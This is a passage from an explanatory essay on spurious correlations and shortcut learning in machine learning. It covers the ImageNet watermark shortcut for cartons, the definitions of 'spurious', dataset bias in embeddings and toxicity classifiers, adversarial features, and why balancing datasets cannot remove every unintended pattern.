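# Is it possible, or wise, to remove every unintended correlation a model learns?

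## How a model comes to rely on patterns nobody intended

A machine-learning model usually learns more from its examples than its developers intended. A model trained to name the objects in photographs may also learn what tends to appear behind them. A model trained to predict text learns the prejudices of the people who wrote it along with their grammar. An unintended pattern is any regularity that a model learns without anyone meaning to teach it. Some of these patterns lead to unfair treatment of people, some stop working when conditions change, and many are ordinary, useful knowledge.

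ImageNet, for years the standard training and test collection in computer vision, holds more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. One class is "carton", and many of its training photographs have Chinese characters across the middle: a watermark with the name of a carton factory, or of someone to contact there. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, mapped which pixels drove a standard network's decisions and found that the network was treating the characters as evidence of a carton. (Clever Hans was a Berlin horse that seemed to do arithmetic and was in fact reading its examiner's body language.)

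In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) laid a half-transparent line of Chinese characters over every photograph in ImageNet's validation set, which is used to test models, and called the result ImageNet-W. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used image network, fell from 76.1% on the original photographs to 49.4% on those with the characters.

Text across a picture also hides parts of it, so some of that loss would probably have happened anyway. The result for real cartons is more telling, because covering a box with characters should make it harder to recognise. ResNet-50 got only 48% of the carton test photographs right when none had a watermark, but its accuracy rose by 40 points when Li and colleagues covered them with characters. ImageNet has only 50 test photographs per class, so the figure is coarse, but 20 more correct answers out of 50 is too large a gain to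 be noise. The text did not have to match the exact wording in the training photographs, but its appearance mattered. The Chinese numerals from one to six lowered ResNet-50's overall accuracy by 6.1 points, and a line of Korean lowered it by 12.3.

These results date from December 2022, with a revision in March 2023, and cover the models of that time. Models with far more training data still lost accuracy, but less of it. A version of CLIP, which learns by matching images to captions, was trained on about two billion web images and lost 3.6 points on ImageNet-W. It also gained 16 points on real cartons, though it had never trained on ImageNet. Li and colleagues found that carton photographs in its own training collection, LAION, carry watermarks too, which probably explains the gain. It isn't clear that more data made the loss smaller, since a large network trained on ImageNet alone lost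 3.5 points.

### Why training error cannot choose between two rules

A feature is any property of an input that a model can compute and use, such as an edge, a colour, the flaps of a box or a row of characters. For the label "carton", the shape of the box is a core feature because it determines the right answer. The watermark's link to the label is a spurious correlation, because it holds in the training photographs but a watermark doesn't make an object a carton. Researchers use stricter and looser definitions of "spurious". A shortcut is a decision rule that uses a spurious correlation instead of core features.

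Training does nothing to rule shortcuts out. The developer supplies *n* examples, each an input *x* with its right answer *y*, and training adjusts the model's internal weights in small steps to lower the average error:

$$L(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here *f* is the rule that the model currently computes, and ℓ is the penalty for answering *f*(*x*) when the truth is *y*. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* that the spurious attribute does not appear in this objective. The formula depends on *f* only through its outputs on the *n* training inputs. If a second rule *g* gives the same outputs on those inputs, then *L*(*f*) = *L*(*g*), however much the two rules disagree on other inputs. If every carton photograph had the watermark and no other photograph did, "has the shape of a box" and "has characters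 across the middle" would be two such rules.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, the moons were always at the top left or bottom right, and the moons were a little smaller. At least three rules separate these pictures perfectly: go by shape, go by position, or count the white pixels. People go by shape, but the network went by position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the stars and moons were moved elsewhere.

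The usual safeguard is to hold back a random share of the data and test the model on it. This catches a model that has memorised its examples, but not one that relies on shortcuts, because the held-back share contains the same correlations. Telling the rules apart requires a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. ImageNet-W introduces such a shift deliberately, while the unmarked cartons in ImageNet's own test photographs introduced one by accident, which led to the 48% figure.

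A cruder shift is to remove the input altogether, and recent models still do suspiciously well without it. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) includes a task about the symmetry of silhouettes. Three models that answer questions about images, Qwen3.5-27B, Gemma4-31B and GLM-4.6V-Flash, scored 57%, 56% and 58% on it, and each scored exactly the same with the images removed. Guessing the most frequent answer can produce scores like these. *Chimera* (2025), which tested 15 such models on questions about diagrams, likewise found that answering without the diagram was the most serious of the three shortcuts it examined.

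Many carton photographs in ImageNet had no watermark, so a rule that used the watermark alone would have made mistakes, and training would have pushed against it. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) studied this case in *Complexity Matters*, using strings of +1s and −1s. A core function of the string determined the right answer, and a simpler, spurious function of other positions agreed with it most of the time. Given unlimited fresh examples, small networks eventually learned the core function perfectly, even when the spurious one agreed with it 99% of the time. But they took longer when the spurious function was simpler or agreed with the core one more often, and with limited data this delay left them less robust. The networks also retained the spurious function internally after they had learned the core one.

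Which rule a model learns therefore depends on its inductive bias, which is whatever makes it learn one rule rather than another when both fit the training data. Some of this bias comes from the architecture. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, could not have learned the position shortcut in the stars and moons example. Some also comes from the error formula and from the procedure that lowers the error, which tends to find simple functions first. High-contrast characters in a fixed place are presumably simpler to detect than a box seen from any angle.

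In the carton results, the characters lowered accuracy by very different amounts in networks that scored almost the same on ordinary photographs. When the training recipe for ResNet-50 included Mixup, a technique that blends pairs of training images, the network again scored 76.1% on ordinary photographs, but the characters lowered its accuracy by 18.6 points instead of 26.7. ViT-B/32, a network of a different design trained on the same photographs, scored 75.9% and lost 8.7 points. The ordinary test scores would have given no reason to choose one of the three over the others.

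D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified when it can produce many models with equally good test scores. They found this in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and health-record prediction. Changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the arbitrary choices in training, often produced a model that behaved differently in stress tests. They contrast this with a structural conflict, in which the model that scores best on the training distribution has to use the spurious feature. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink reflected a doctor's judgment, which may have drawn on things the photograph did not show, so no rule that ignored the ink could score as well on those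 photographs. When training is merely underspecified, a good rule that ignores the spurious feature already exists and the task is to steer training towards it, whereas resolving a structural conflict means giving up some accuracy on data like the training data.

### What a model encodes and what it uses

Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers, which later layers use to compute the answer. This list is the model's representation of the input. A representation encodes a feature if the feature can be recovered from the numbers, which researchers usually check by training a small separate classifier on them.

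Encoding a feature is different from relying on it. Reliance is the degree to which changing the feature changes the output. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) puts the condition formally. A classifier *f* with input *O* uses a feature *M* if, for some pair of values,

$$P\big(f(O)\mid do(M=m_1)\big) \neq P\big(f(O)\mid do(M=m_2)\big)$$

where *do* means that an experimenter sets the feature, instead of waiting for inputs that happen to have it. ImageNet-W comes close to being this experiment: the same photographs, with and without characters. The same work proves that a feature can be readable from a representation while the output ignores it. The proof needs only one classifier whose answer depends entirely on something else. Real networks do this as well. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites language models that encode grammatical properties their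 training task never called for, and evidence that how easily a property can be read out is a poor guide to how much it matters for behaviour.

### Three things that "removing a correlation" can mean

Removing the watermark correlation can mean removing it from the training data, changing the model's representation so that it no longer encodes the watermark, or making the model's output no longer depend on the watermark. Methods for doing one of these often have no effect on the others.

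A developer could change the training data by deleting the watermarked cartons from ImageNet, or by adding watermarks to photographs of everything else so that the watermark no longer indicates a carton. Either step helps only models trained afterwards. A ResNet-50 that has already been trained keeps its weights, so it still encodes the watermark and relies on it. Cleaning ImageNet would not have helped CLIP either, because CLIP learned from LAION.

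A model can learn to rely less on a pattern without representing it any differently. Li and colleagues retrained only the last layer of ResNet-50, using ImageNet together with copies of its photographs that had random Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters in random places. The drop in accuracy on ImageNet-W shrank from 25.4 points to 5.8, and the watermark's boost to accuracy on real cartons shrank from 30 points to 14. The layers below were frozen, so the representation reaching the last layer did not change. It still encoded the watermark, but the new last layer gave it less weight. Qiu and colleagues explain the success of last-layer retraining in their own experiments the same way.

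That experiment changed the training data too. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* did without even that.

That 2022 paper split one layer's representation of cartons in VGG16, an older image network, into four parts, one of which responded mainly to the characters. The method subtracts whatever that part adds to the "carton" score beyond its usual amount, without changing the training data, the weights or the representation. The test used cartons and four classes that VGG16 tends to confuse with them: crates, envelopes, packets and safes. Watermarks on a quarter of the non-carton photographs lowered accuracy from about 82% to 76%. The subtraction recovered 3.6 points, compared with 4.8 for retraining the last layer on watermarked photographs.

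A different approach is to erase the watermark from the model's representation. Anders and colleagues look for the direction, in the space of a layer's numbers, along which images with an artefact differ from images without it, then set every image to the same value along that direction. They showed this on other ImageNet artefacts, such as the mannequin heads that often appear under stoles. *SwordBench* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for this type of erasure, includes ImageNet-W. Erasure leaves the correlation in the training data, so the next model trained on them can learn it too.

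If no trace of the watermark survives in a layer that all later computation passes through, the output cannot depend on the watermark. But a network may encode the watermark without relying on it, as a ResNet-50 with a perfectly retrained last layer would. Erasing the watermark would then change the representation without reducing reliance, which was already zero.

### Possible and wise

Whether it is possible to remove every unintended pattern and whether it is wise are separate questions that can have different answers. Removal is possible if someone can find all the patterns and some procedure can get rid of them, in whichever of these senses matters. Whether it is wise depends on what the patterns are worth and what downsides removing them would have.

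Hardly anyone would defend a model's reliance on the carton watermark, yet a remedy designed specifically for it, by people who knew what the watermark looked like, left some of that reliance in place. Geirhos and colleagues describe a harder case, in which an Amazon hiring tool learned from past decisions to prefer men. Removing that preference was clearly desirable, but the obvious method, deleting applicants' names, failed because the model could infer gender from other details, such as the name of a women's college.

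Image classifiers use grass to recognise cows, and they fail when a cow is on a beach. A developer can weaken this link by adding training images of cows pasted onto other backgrounds. But cows mostly stand on grass, and people also recognise objects faster in the surroundings where they expect to see them. A classifier that ignored grass would do better on the beach, though it might be worse at recognising a cow that is only a distant brown shape in a field.

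## Which unintended patterns are harmful

A learned pattern can be unintended, spurious or harmful, and none of these properties implies another. "Unintended" refers to the developers' intentions, "spurious" to how a feature is connected to the right answer, and "harmful" to the effect on people when a model uses the pattern. The link between grass and cows is unintended and spurious, but a classifier that uses it harms no one. The Amazon hiring tool's bias toward men was also unintended, and it was harmful regardless of how well it predicted the company's past decisions.

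### Definitions of "spurious"

In statistics, a correlation between two things is spurious if neither causes the other, for example because a third thing causes both. Machine-learning researchers rarely hold to this. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, sorted 287 papers by their reasons for calling a correlation spurious, and only 12 relied on causality. The commonest complaint, in 126 papers, was that the correlation failed to generalize to new data. Another 104 called it irrelevant to the task, 80 objected that it did harm, and 53 objected that a person would not use it. (Some papers gave several reasons.)

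Research on language has its own definitions of a spurious correlation. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, found the term used in some papers for correlations that exist for no apparent reason, in others for correlations that fail in new contexts, and in one for every correlation between a single word and a label. When the task is to classify reviews as positive or negative, the correlation between "amazing" and the positive label, as in "The pizza was amazing", is spurious under some of these definitions but not others.

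Under the causal definition, the correlation between a word and a label is spurious if changing the word would not change the right answer. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) gives the example of a positive review that contains the words "pizza" and "amazing". Changing "pizza" to "movie" leaves the review positive, while changing "amazing" to "greasy" makes it negative. If reviewers happen to like pizza, the link between "pizza" and a positive label is therefore spurious, but the link between "amazing" and a positive label is not. The direction of causation is less clear than this example suggests, because a reviewer presumably had the opinion first and chose the word to express it. Eisenstein treats the text as the cause of the label, which fits the case of an annotator who has only the text to go on.

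"Amazing" is not spurious under the "no apparent reason" definition either, since it is a word of praise. The standard example of a correlation that is spurious under this definition comes from SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The words "cat" and "sleeping" are correlated with contradiction there, more because of how the annotators wrote their sentences than because of what the words mean. But what counts as an apparent reason is partly subjective. "Not" is also correlated with contradiction in SNLI, and Schwartz and Stanovsky note that some people would call that correlation genuine.

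Whether the word "amazing" reliably signals a positive review depends on where the model is used. It usually does on an ordinary review site, but not among sarcastic complaints, and a model that looks only for this word will misread "not amazing" anywhere. If harmful patterns are those that fail to generalize, someone has to decide how much failure is too much.

The strict view comes from Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*. For a task with two labels, they require that

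$$p(y \mid x_i) = 0.5 \quad \text{for every } i$$

where *y* is the label and *x<sub>i</sub>* is a single feature, such as the presence of one word. Most reviews that contain "amazing" are positive, so the word breaks the condition and its correlation with the label is spurious. Their reason is that a competent speaker would never judge a review by one word, because the meaning of a sentence lies in how its words combine. The condition is very demanding. When Gardner and colleagues tested SNLI against the three-label version of it, a very large number of words failed, including "for" and "to".

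Eisenstein shows that a word can fail the strict definition but pass the causal one, or the reverse. "Pizza" can predict the label without affecting it, as above. For the reverse, suppose that "was amazing", "wasn't disappointing", "was disappointing" and "wasn't amazing" are equally common. "Amazing" then appears in half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones, so on its own it doesn't help predict the label, and it passes the strict definition. But replacing it with "disappointing" reverses the meaning of any review that contains it.

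Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, replace the yes-or-no verdict with two probabilities:

$$PN = p\big(Y(X_i \neq x_i) \neq y \mid X_i = x_i,\ Y = y\big)$$

$$PS = p\big(Y(X_i = x_i) = y \mid X_i \neq x_i,\ Y \neq y\big)$$

*PN*, the probability of necessity, is the chance that replacing the word in a review with another suitable word would change the review's label. *PS*, the probability of sufficiency, is the chance that adding the word to a review with a different label would produce the label in question. Both are averages over contexts, and Joshi and colleagues define spuriousness as 1 − *PS*. A director's name scores near zero on both because it has no bearing on whether the reviewer liked the film. "Not" has a high *PN* and a low *PS* because a reader needs it to judge the review but can't judge by it alone.

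"Amazing" would probably have a fairly high but imperfect *PS*, since "an amazing waste of time" is still a complaint. It is therefore slightly spurious. Joshi and colleagues concede that almost every other feature of language is too, and suggest that in practice a high *PS* should be enough to treat a feature as not spurious. Their more useful point is that a good model has to rely on words like "not", but it is a mistake to ignore the words around them.

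### Patterns that fail and patterns that wrong people

The carton watermark was an easy case because it is spurious under all these definitions and relying on it does not wrong anyone. The table sorts it and some harder cases by two questions that developers often treat as one.

| Learned pattern | Does it survive distribution shift? | Does using it wrong anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese watermark → "carton" | No | No |
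| "Amazing" → positive review | Mostly, except in sarcasm and after "not" | No |
| "Joe Biden" as the default answer to "Who is the president of the U.S.?" | No: it expired in January 2025 | No |
| A hospital's metal tag on a chest X-ray → pneumonia | No: other hospitals place the tag differently | Yes, when it leads to a wrong diagnosis |
| African American English → "offensive" | Yes, wherever annotators share the same bias | Yes: it silences ordinary speech |
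| "Gay" or "lesbian" → "toxic" | Largely: these groups do attract a lot of abuse | Yes: it penalises neutral mentions |
| Nurse → woman, CEO → man | Yes, for as long as the jobs stay this unequal | It can, by reinforcing a stereotype or counting against an applicant |

The X-ray case comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), which used 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions. The network had learned to detect a metal token that technicians put on the patient before taking the X-ray. Technicians at different hospitals put it in slightly different places, so its position indicated the hospital, and therefore how common pneumonia was there. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020) found a similar weakness in models for detecting COVID-19, which lost half of their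 predictive performance on X-rays from new hospital systems. Training on X-rays from a single region did not prevent the drop. In cases like these, the pattern harms patients by producing wrong answers, so a model that stopped failing at new hospitals would also stop causing this harm.

Better generalization would not necessarily remove a model's bias against a dialect. In 2019 Sap and colleagues found that models trained on widely used hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. The same year, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets and found racial bias in all five. The review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes both studies and traces part of the problem to the annotators who labeled the data. When Sap and colleagues told annotators which dialect a tweet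 was probably in, they became significantly less likely to call it offensive. In a later study, annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic.

A model trained on biased labels can score well on held-out data because it has learned the bias, and it will keep scoring well on any new dataset with the same flaw. Its actual errors can still be severe. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) cites false positive rates of up to 46% when classifiers check text in African American English for abuse, and warns that models may learn the association even from perfect labels. These errors mostly harm Black people. Platforms suppress their posts more often, as *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) points out, and the dialect they are penalised for is often a marker of cultural identity.

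Schwartz and Stanovsky use the example of asking who the US president is. In 2022, the sensible answer without further context was Joe Biden, but it was Donald Trump in a conversation about 2019 and Josiah Bartlet in one about the first season of *The West Wing*. They argue that understanding language depends on defaults like this one. A model that still answers Joe Biden by default is out of date, but it hasn't treated anyone unfairly.

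The last two rows involve protected attributes, which are characteristics that discrimination law covers, such as race, sex and sexual orientation. An image generator asked for pictures of a nurse and a CEO might return mostly women in hospitals and men in boardrooms. Bell and Wang observe that most nurses worldwide are women and most CEOs of large American companies are men. They also describe the link between mentions of minority groups and toxic comments as true and stable, because these groups receive so much abuse online. A moderation system that uses this link will still penalise people who call themselves gay in a friendly post.

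These biases are harmful but not spurious, at least as most of the 126 papers on generalization use the term. Someone who prefers the causal definition can object that the toxicity correlation is spurious, because mentioning a group does not make a comment toxic. But a developer who removed only the correlations that break down on new data would leave both biases in place. The correlations are also accurate about groups rather than individuals. If a screening model gives a man a low score for a nursing job, it does not help him that the score is based on correct employment statistics.

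Using a protected attribute does not always do much harm. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, 95% of the people with blond hair are women, so models trained to recognise hair colour tend to use gender as a clue. Researchers usually call this correlation spurious because it involves gender. Bell and Wang doubt that it does anyone significant harm.

### Facts and prejudice from the same word counts

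The link between women and nursing is a fact about employment and also part of a stereotype. A model that learns from text has no obvious way to learn the fact without the stereotype. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) demonstrated this with word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. The paper used existing embeddings from GloVe, a method that computed 300 numbers for each word from counts of the words that occurred near it in a web crawl of 840 billion words.

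Their test imitates the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair concepts such as flowers and pleasantness. Similarity between lists of numbers takes the place of reaction time. For a word *w*, a set *A* of pleasant words and a set *B* of unpleasant ones, the association is

$$s(w, A, B) = \underset{a \in A}{\text{mean}}\, \cos(w, a) - \underset{b \in B}{\text{mean}}\, \cos(w, b)$$

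where cos is the cosine of the angle between two words' lists, which is larger for words that occur in similar company. To compare flowers with insects, Caliskan and colleagues took the average association for each set, subtracted one from the other and divided by the standard deviation across all the words in both sets.

Word embeddings reproduced every human association that Caliskan and colleagues tested. Flowers were more closely associated with pleasantness than insects were, with an effect size of 1.50 (psychologists consider 0.8 large). European American names were also more closely associated with pleasantness than African American names were, at 1.41. Male names were closer to career words and female names to family words, at 1.81. Caliskan and colleagues warn against comparing these effect sizes directly with the human ones, because the "subjects" in their test are words, not people.

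Some of the names came from a field experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers nearly 5,000 résumés that were identical except for the applicant's name. Applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to get an interview than those with African American names. In the embeddings, the European American names were also more closely associated with pleasant words, with an effect size of 1.50 or 1.28, depending on the list of pleasant words.

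Caliskan and colleagues then used almost the same formula to test whether the associations matched facts. They measured how strongly the names of 50 occupations were associated with female words, and compared the results with the share of women in each occupation in the United States in 2015. The correlation was 0.90. For first names that both men and women use, the correlation with the 1990 census was 0.84.

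So a single training procedure, which only counted neighbouring words, had produced associations that linked flowers with pleasantness, reflected the make-up of the American workforce and linked white people's names with pleasantness more strongly than other names. Not every expected prejudice turns up in this kind of test. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) also found that European American names had more pleasant associations, but found no clear difference in sentiment between men's and women's names.

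An earlier draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), draws a stronger conclusion about removal. It uses "bias" for any prior information and "prejudice" for the harmful kind, which it calls "identifiable only by its negative consequences". By that definition, no algorithm could eliminate prejudice by examining the text alone, because the consequences occur in society. The draft argues that a system would have to compensate for its prejudices rather than avoid acquiring them.

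That argument seems right about identifying prejudices, but it may still be possible to remove one once someone has pointed it out. The experiment measured only what the embeddings encode, not whether a résumé screener built on them would rely on the pleasantness of applicants' names.

### Useful patterns that people cannot see

A pattern that no person could notice can still be a real feature of the data rather than a fluke of the training set. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered too slightly for people to notice, but in a way that makes a classifier give the wrong answer. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that these alterations often change real features that predict the label well but that small changes to the image can reverse. Many researchers had regarded the errors as quirks of the models.

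They define this for two labels, *y* = +1 and *y* = −1. A feature *f* is useful if it is correlated with the label,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y \cdot f(x)\big] \geq \rho > 0$$

and it is robust if some correlation remains after the most damaging change δ from a permitted set of small ones:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x + \delta)\Big] \geq \gamma > 0$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. Ordinary training rewards a useful feature whether or not it is robust.

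To find out whether such features exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. For example, they might take a picture of a dog, pick the new label "cat" at random, and adjust the pixels very slightly until an ordinary classifier classified the picture as a cat. The picture still looked like a dog to people, but they stored it under the label "cat". They did this to the whole training set, trained a new classifier on it, and tested that classifier on normal, correctly labelled photographs.

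On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, the new classifier was 63.3% accurate, compared with 95.3% for a normally trained classifier and 10% for random guessing. On a reduced version of ImageNet, the new classifier was 87.9% accurate and the normally trained one was 96.6% accurate.

The adjustments might also have slightly altered the visible features, and a follow-up by Goh found that this could account for a small amount of the accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues addressed this in a second version of the experiment by giving all the images from one class the same wrong label, so that every dog might be labelled "cat". A classifier that learned from visible features would then be systematically wrong on normal photographs. The networks still reached 43.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the reduced ImageNet, so they must have learned a good deal from patterns that people can't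 see.

These patterns are an extreme example of how a correlation can be unintended without being spurious. No developer could have meant to teach them, and no person would use them, yet they gave correct answers on new photographs. They do fail when someone tampers with the image. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether they are artefacts or knowledge that human eyes are too weak to pick up, and whether people would sort objects by them if they could see them.

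The finding does not cover every adversarial example. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) accepts that the invisible features generalize, but describes other adversarial images that don't rely on them and instead exploit blind spots in one model's weights. Ilyas and colleagues allowed for that possibility in 2019.

### Spurious for what purpose?

Whether the invisible patterns are spurious seems to depend on what the classifier is for. They help it sort holiday photographs, but they are a weakness if an attacker may tamper with the images. Gardner and colleagues say much the same about the word "amazing", which is useful for sorting reviews correctly but a "red herring" for finding out whether a machine understands language.

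Bell and Wang generalize this, arguing that whether a correlation is spurious depends on what somebody wants from the model. They identify four separate complaints about the X-ray token: it has nothing to do with lungs, it fails at other hospitals, no doctor would use it, and relying on it could harm a patient. Someone who objects only to its failure at other hospitals could accept a model used only where it was trained, but the complaint that the token has nothing to do with lungs would still apply there.

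Even the definitions of "spurious" that sound objective depend on a purpose. A correlation generalizes only to particular new conditions, and one can always imagine others in which it fails, so requiring it to hold everywhere would make every correlation spurious. Relevance also depends on the purpose. In one ImageNet photograph labeled "tench", a person is holding up a fish, and that person is irrelevant to naming the fish but essential to describing the picture.

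Even the causal definition, which can be applied without knowing a model's purpose, doesn't determine which correlations the model should use. The moon affects both the tides and the brightness of the night, so the correlation between tides and brightness is spurious in the statistical sense. But it is stable, and someone might predict the tide reasonably well from the brightness of the night.

One objection to this account is that it provides no neutral list of correlations to remove. Two developers with the same data and the same model could draw up different lists without either being mistaken. The problem is worse for a general-purpose language model because its users want incompatible things. A historian may want a picture of a 1950s hospital ward to show the nurses as women, while a careers adviser may want pictures of nurses that don't discourage boys from nursing.

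The objection is correct, but it doesn't make the choice arbitrary. Once someone has said what a model is for and where it will run, experiments can often settle whether a pattern serves that purpose, as the tests at new hospitals did. Eisenstein similarly argues, on technical grounds, that no definition of spuriousness means much without knowledge of the domain. For instance, someone has to know that the actors' names should not affect whether a film review counts as positive. On this account, no procedure can identify the patterns to delete using only the model and its data, because someone must first decide what the model is for. Deciding which patterns are harmful is also partly a moral matter. Bell and Wang describe a choice between showing occupations as they are and showing them as they might become, which cannot be settled by measuring the data.

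The fact that nobody intended a model to learn a pattern is a poor reason to remove it. Schwartz and Stanovsky list things that researchers want language models to have learned: that Brasília is the capital of Brazil, that an elephant is taller than a zebra, that people are happy when they receive a gift. A model can learn all of these by predicting the next word in ordinary text, without anyone deciding to teach them. Developers now deliberately train models for some skills, such as programming, but they never individually intended many of the models' other useful abilities. Removing every unintended pattern would remove those abilities too.

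## Removing correlations by changing the training data

A developer who wants a model to ignore a pattern can change the training examples, or how much each one counts, until the pattern no longer predicts the answer. This works well against a single pattern that somebody has already noticed and labelled, but much less well against several patterns at once. A 2022 proof rules out any general method that uses only the examples and their labels.

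### Balancing a dataset

A dataset is balanced for a feature if every label is equally common among the examples that have it. One way to balance a dataset is to add examples. VQA2.0, a collection of questions about pictures, pairs each question from an earlier version, such as "Who is wearing glasses?", with a second picture that has a different answer. A model that ignores the pictures can get at most one of each pair right.

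The other way to change the data is to remove examples, as in adversarial filtering. To build SWAG, a test of common sense, researchers ran a model over candidate questions and discarded the ones it solved easily, on the theory that easy questions contain giveaways. Schwartz and Stanovsky describe what followed as an arms race. The first models scored 59% on SWAG, and larger ones soon reached 86%. On HellaSWAG, its successor, scores rose from 47% to 93%. Schwartz and Stanovsky take this as a sign that bigger models find subtler correlations. The scores alone can't show that, since the models may also have improved at the task itself.

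Their main argument doesn't depend on the arms race. It starts with a dataset of four phrases:

| Phrase | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each of the four words appears once in a positive phrase and once in a negative one, so no single word predicts the label and the dataset passes Gardner and colleagues' strict test. But a model can still score perfectly by memorising the four pairs. It would then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good", and it would have no basis for labelling "good" on its own. Preventing this would require balancing pairs of words too.

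In some tasks, though, the pairs are all there is to learn. The function XOR ("exclusive or"), for example, takes two bits and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1.

| Input | Label in the original data | Label of the example that balancing adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 1 | 0 | 1 |

The original four examples are already balanced for single bits. For instance, when the first bit is 0, the label is 0 once and 1 once. Balancing the pairs means adding every input again with the opposite label, and then no model can learn to predict the label from the input. The four phrases express the same function in words, because "not" reverses whatever follows it. Balancing their pairs would add a "very good" marked negative and ruin that dataset in the same way.

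The general result follows from the definition. If the longest document in a dataset has *n* words, then balancing every combination of up to *n* features gives

$$p(y \mid x_1, \dots, x_n) = \frac{1}{|Y|}$$

for every document and every label *y*, where |*Y*| is the number of labels. All of the signal is gone, and the best possible model can only guess.

Less balancing might remove the spurious correlations and still leave enough signal. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether such a middle point exists and whether an algorithm could find it. Their argument also treats every combination of words as equally suspect. A developer who already knows that "not good" is a fair reason to call a review negative, and that the director's name isn't, doesn't need to balance "not good".

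Even if the middle point exists, Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt that anyone should want it, because balancing also removes defaults they consider essential to understanding language. If the people in a dataset were unhappy with half of the gifts they received, a model would not learn that people usually like gifts. A reader without context has to assume something, even though defaults sometimes mislead, as when people assume Istanbul is the capital of Turkey because it is the largest city.

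Instead of balancing the data, "On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing" (2022) recommends adding text in which words don't carry their usual meaning, such as negation, sarcasm and metaphor, or letting a model decline to answer. In its example, RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model, was fine-tuned on film reviews and given a sentence in which the writer says that, to their great surprise, a film was different from what they had expected. The sentence doesn't reveal whether the writer liked the film, but the model called it positive with 99.99% confidence, and "great" or "surprise" was among the three words that influenced it most. This single example shows that the problem occurs, but not how often.

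They make an exception for social biases, where they want to stop models from having a default, although they consider balancing a limited tool there too. They also accept that partial balancing is worthwhile, because removing some spurious correlations helps models generalize, and filtered datasets are smaller and cheaper to train on.

The case for partial balancing looks strong when the pattern is known. Waterbirds is a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto water or land backgrounds, with each bird labelled as a waterbird or a landbird. In the standard training set, 95% of the birds are on the matching background. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a ResNet-50 on several versions and measured its worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handles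 worst. This was 38.4% when every training bird was on the matching background, 73.8% when 95% were, and 91.9% when 50% were, which is perfect balance. Kirichenko and colleagues could balance the backgrounds this precisely because they made the pictures themselves and knew that the background was the problem.

### Why some outside information is necessary

*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proved that an algorithm cannot, in general, identify spurious patterns on its own. The paper considers data from several environments, meaning sets of examples from different conditions, such as different hospitals or years. A feature is invariant if it directly causes the label, because its relationship to the label then stays the same across environments. Invariant features roughly correspond to the core features of an image.

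The example uses pictures of the digits 0 and 1, coloured red or green and each labelled 0 or 1. Suppose someone has pooled the pictures from two equally large environments without recording which environment each came from. Shape and colour both match the label in 63.75% of the pictures, only shape in 11.25%, only colour in 21.25%, and neither in 3.75%.

Two processes could have produced these numbers. In the first, the label depends on the shape, which matches it 75% of the time in both environments. Colour is spurious and matches the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, an average of 85%. In the second, the label depends on the colour, which matches it 85% of the time in both environments, while the shape matches it 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other, an average of 75%. With either process, shape and colour both match the label in 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375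 of the pictures across the two environments, and the shares of the other three combinations are also the same.

A learner that sees only the pooled pictures and labels therefore has the same evidence in both worlds and will learn the same model. If that model uses colour, it will fail in the first world when the colours change, and if it uses shape, it will fail in the second. But anyone who knows which environment each picture came from can tell the worlds apart by checking which of the two rates stays constant.

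Lin and colleagues built both worlds and trained several kinds of model in each. In the test pictures, the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time.

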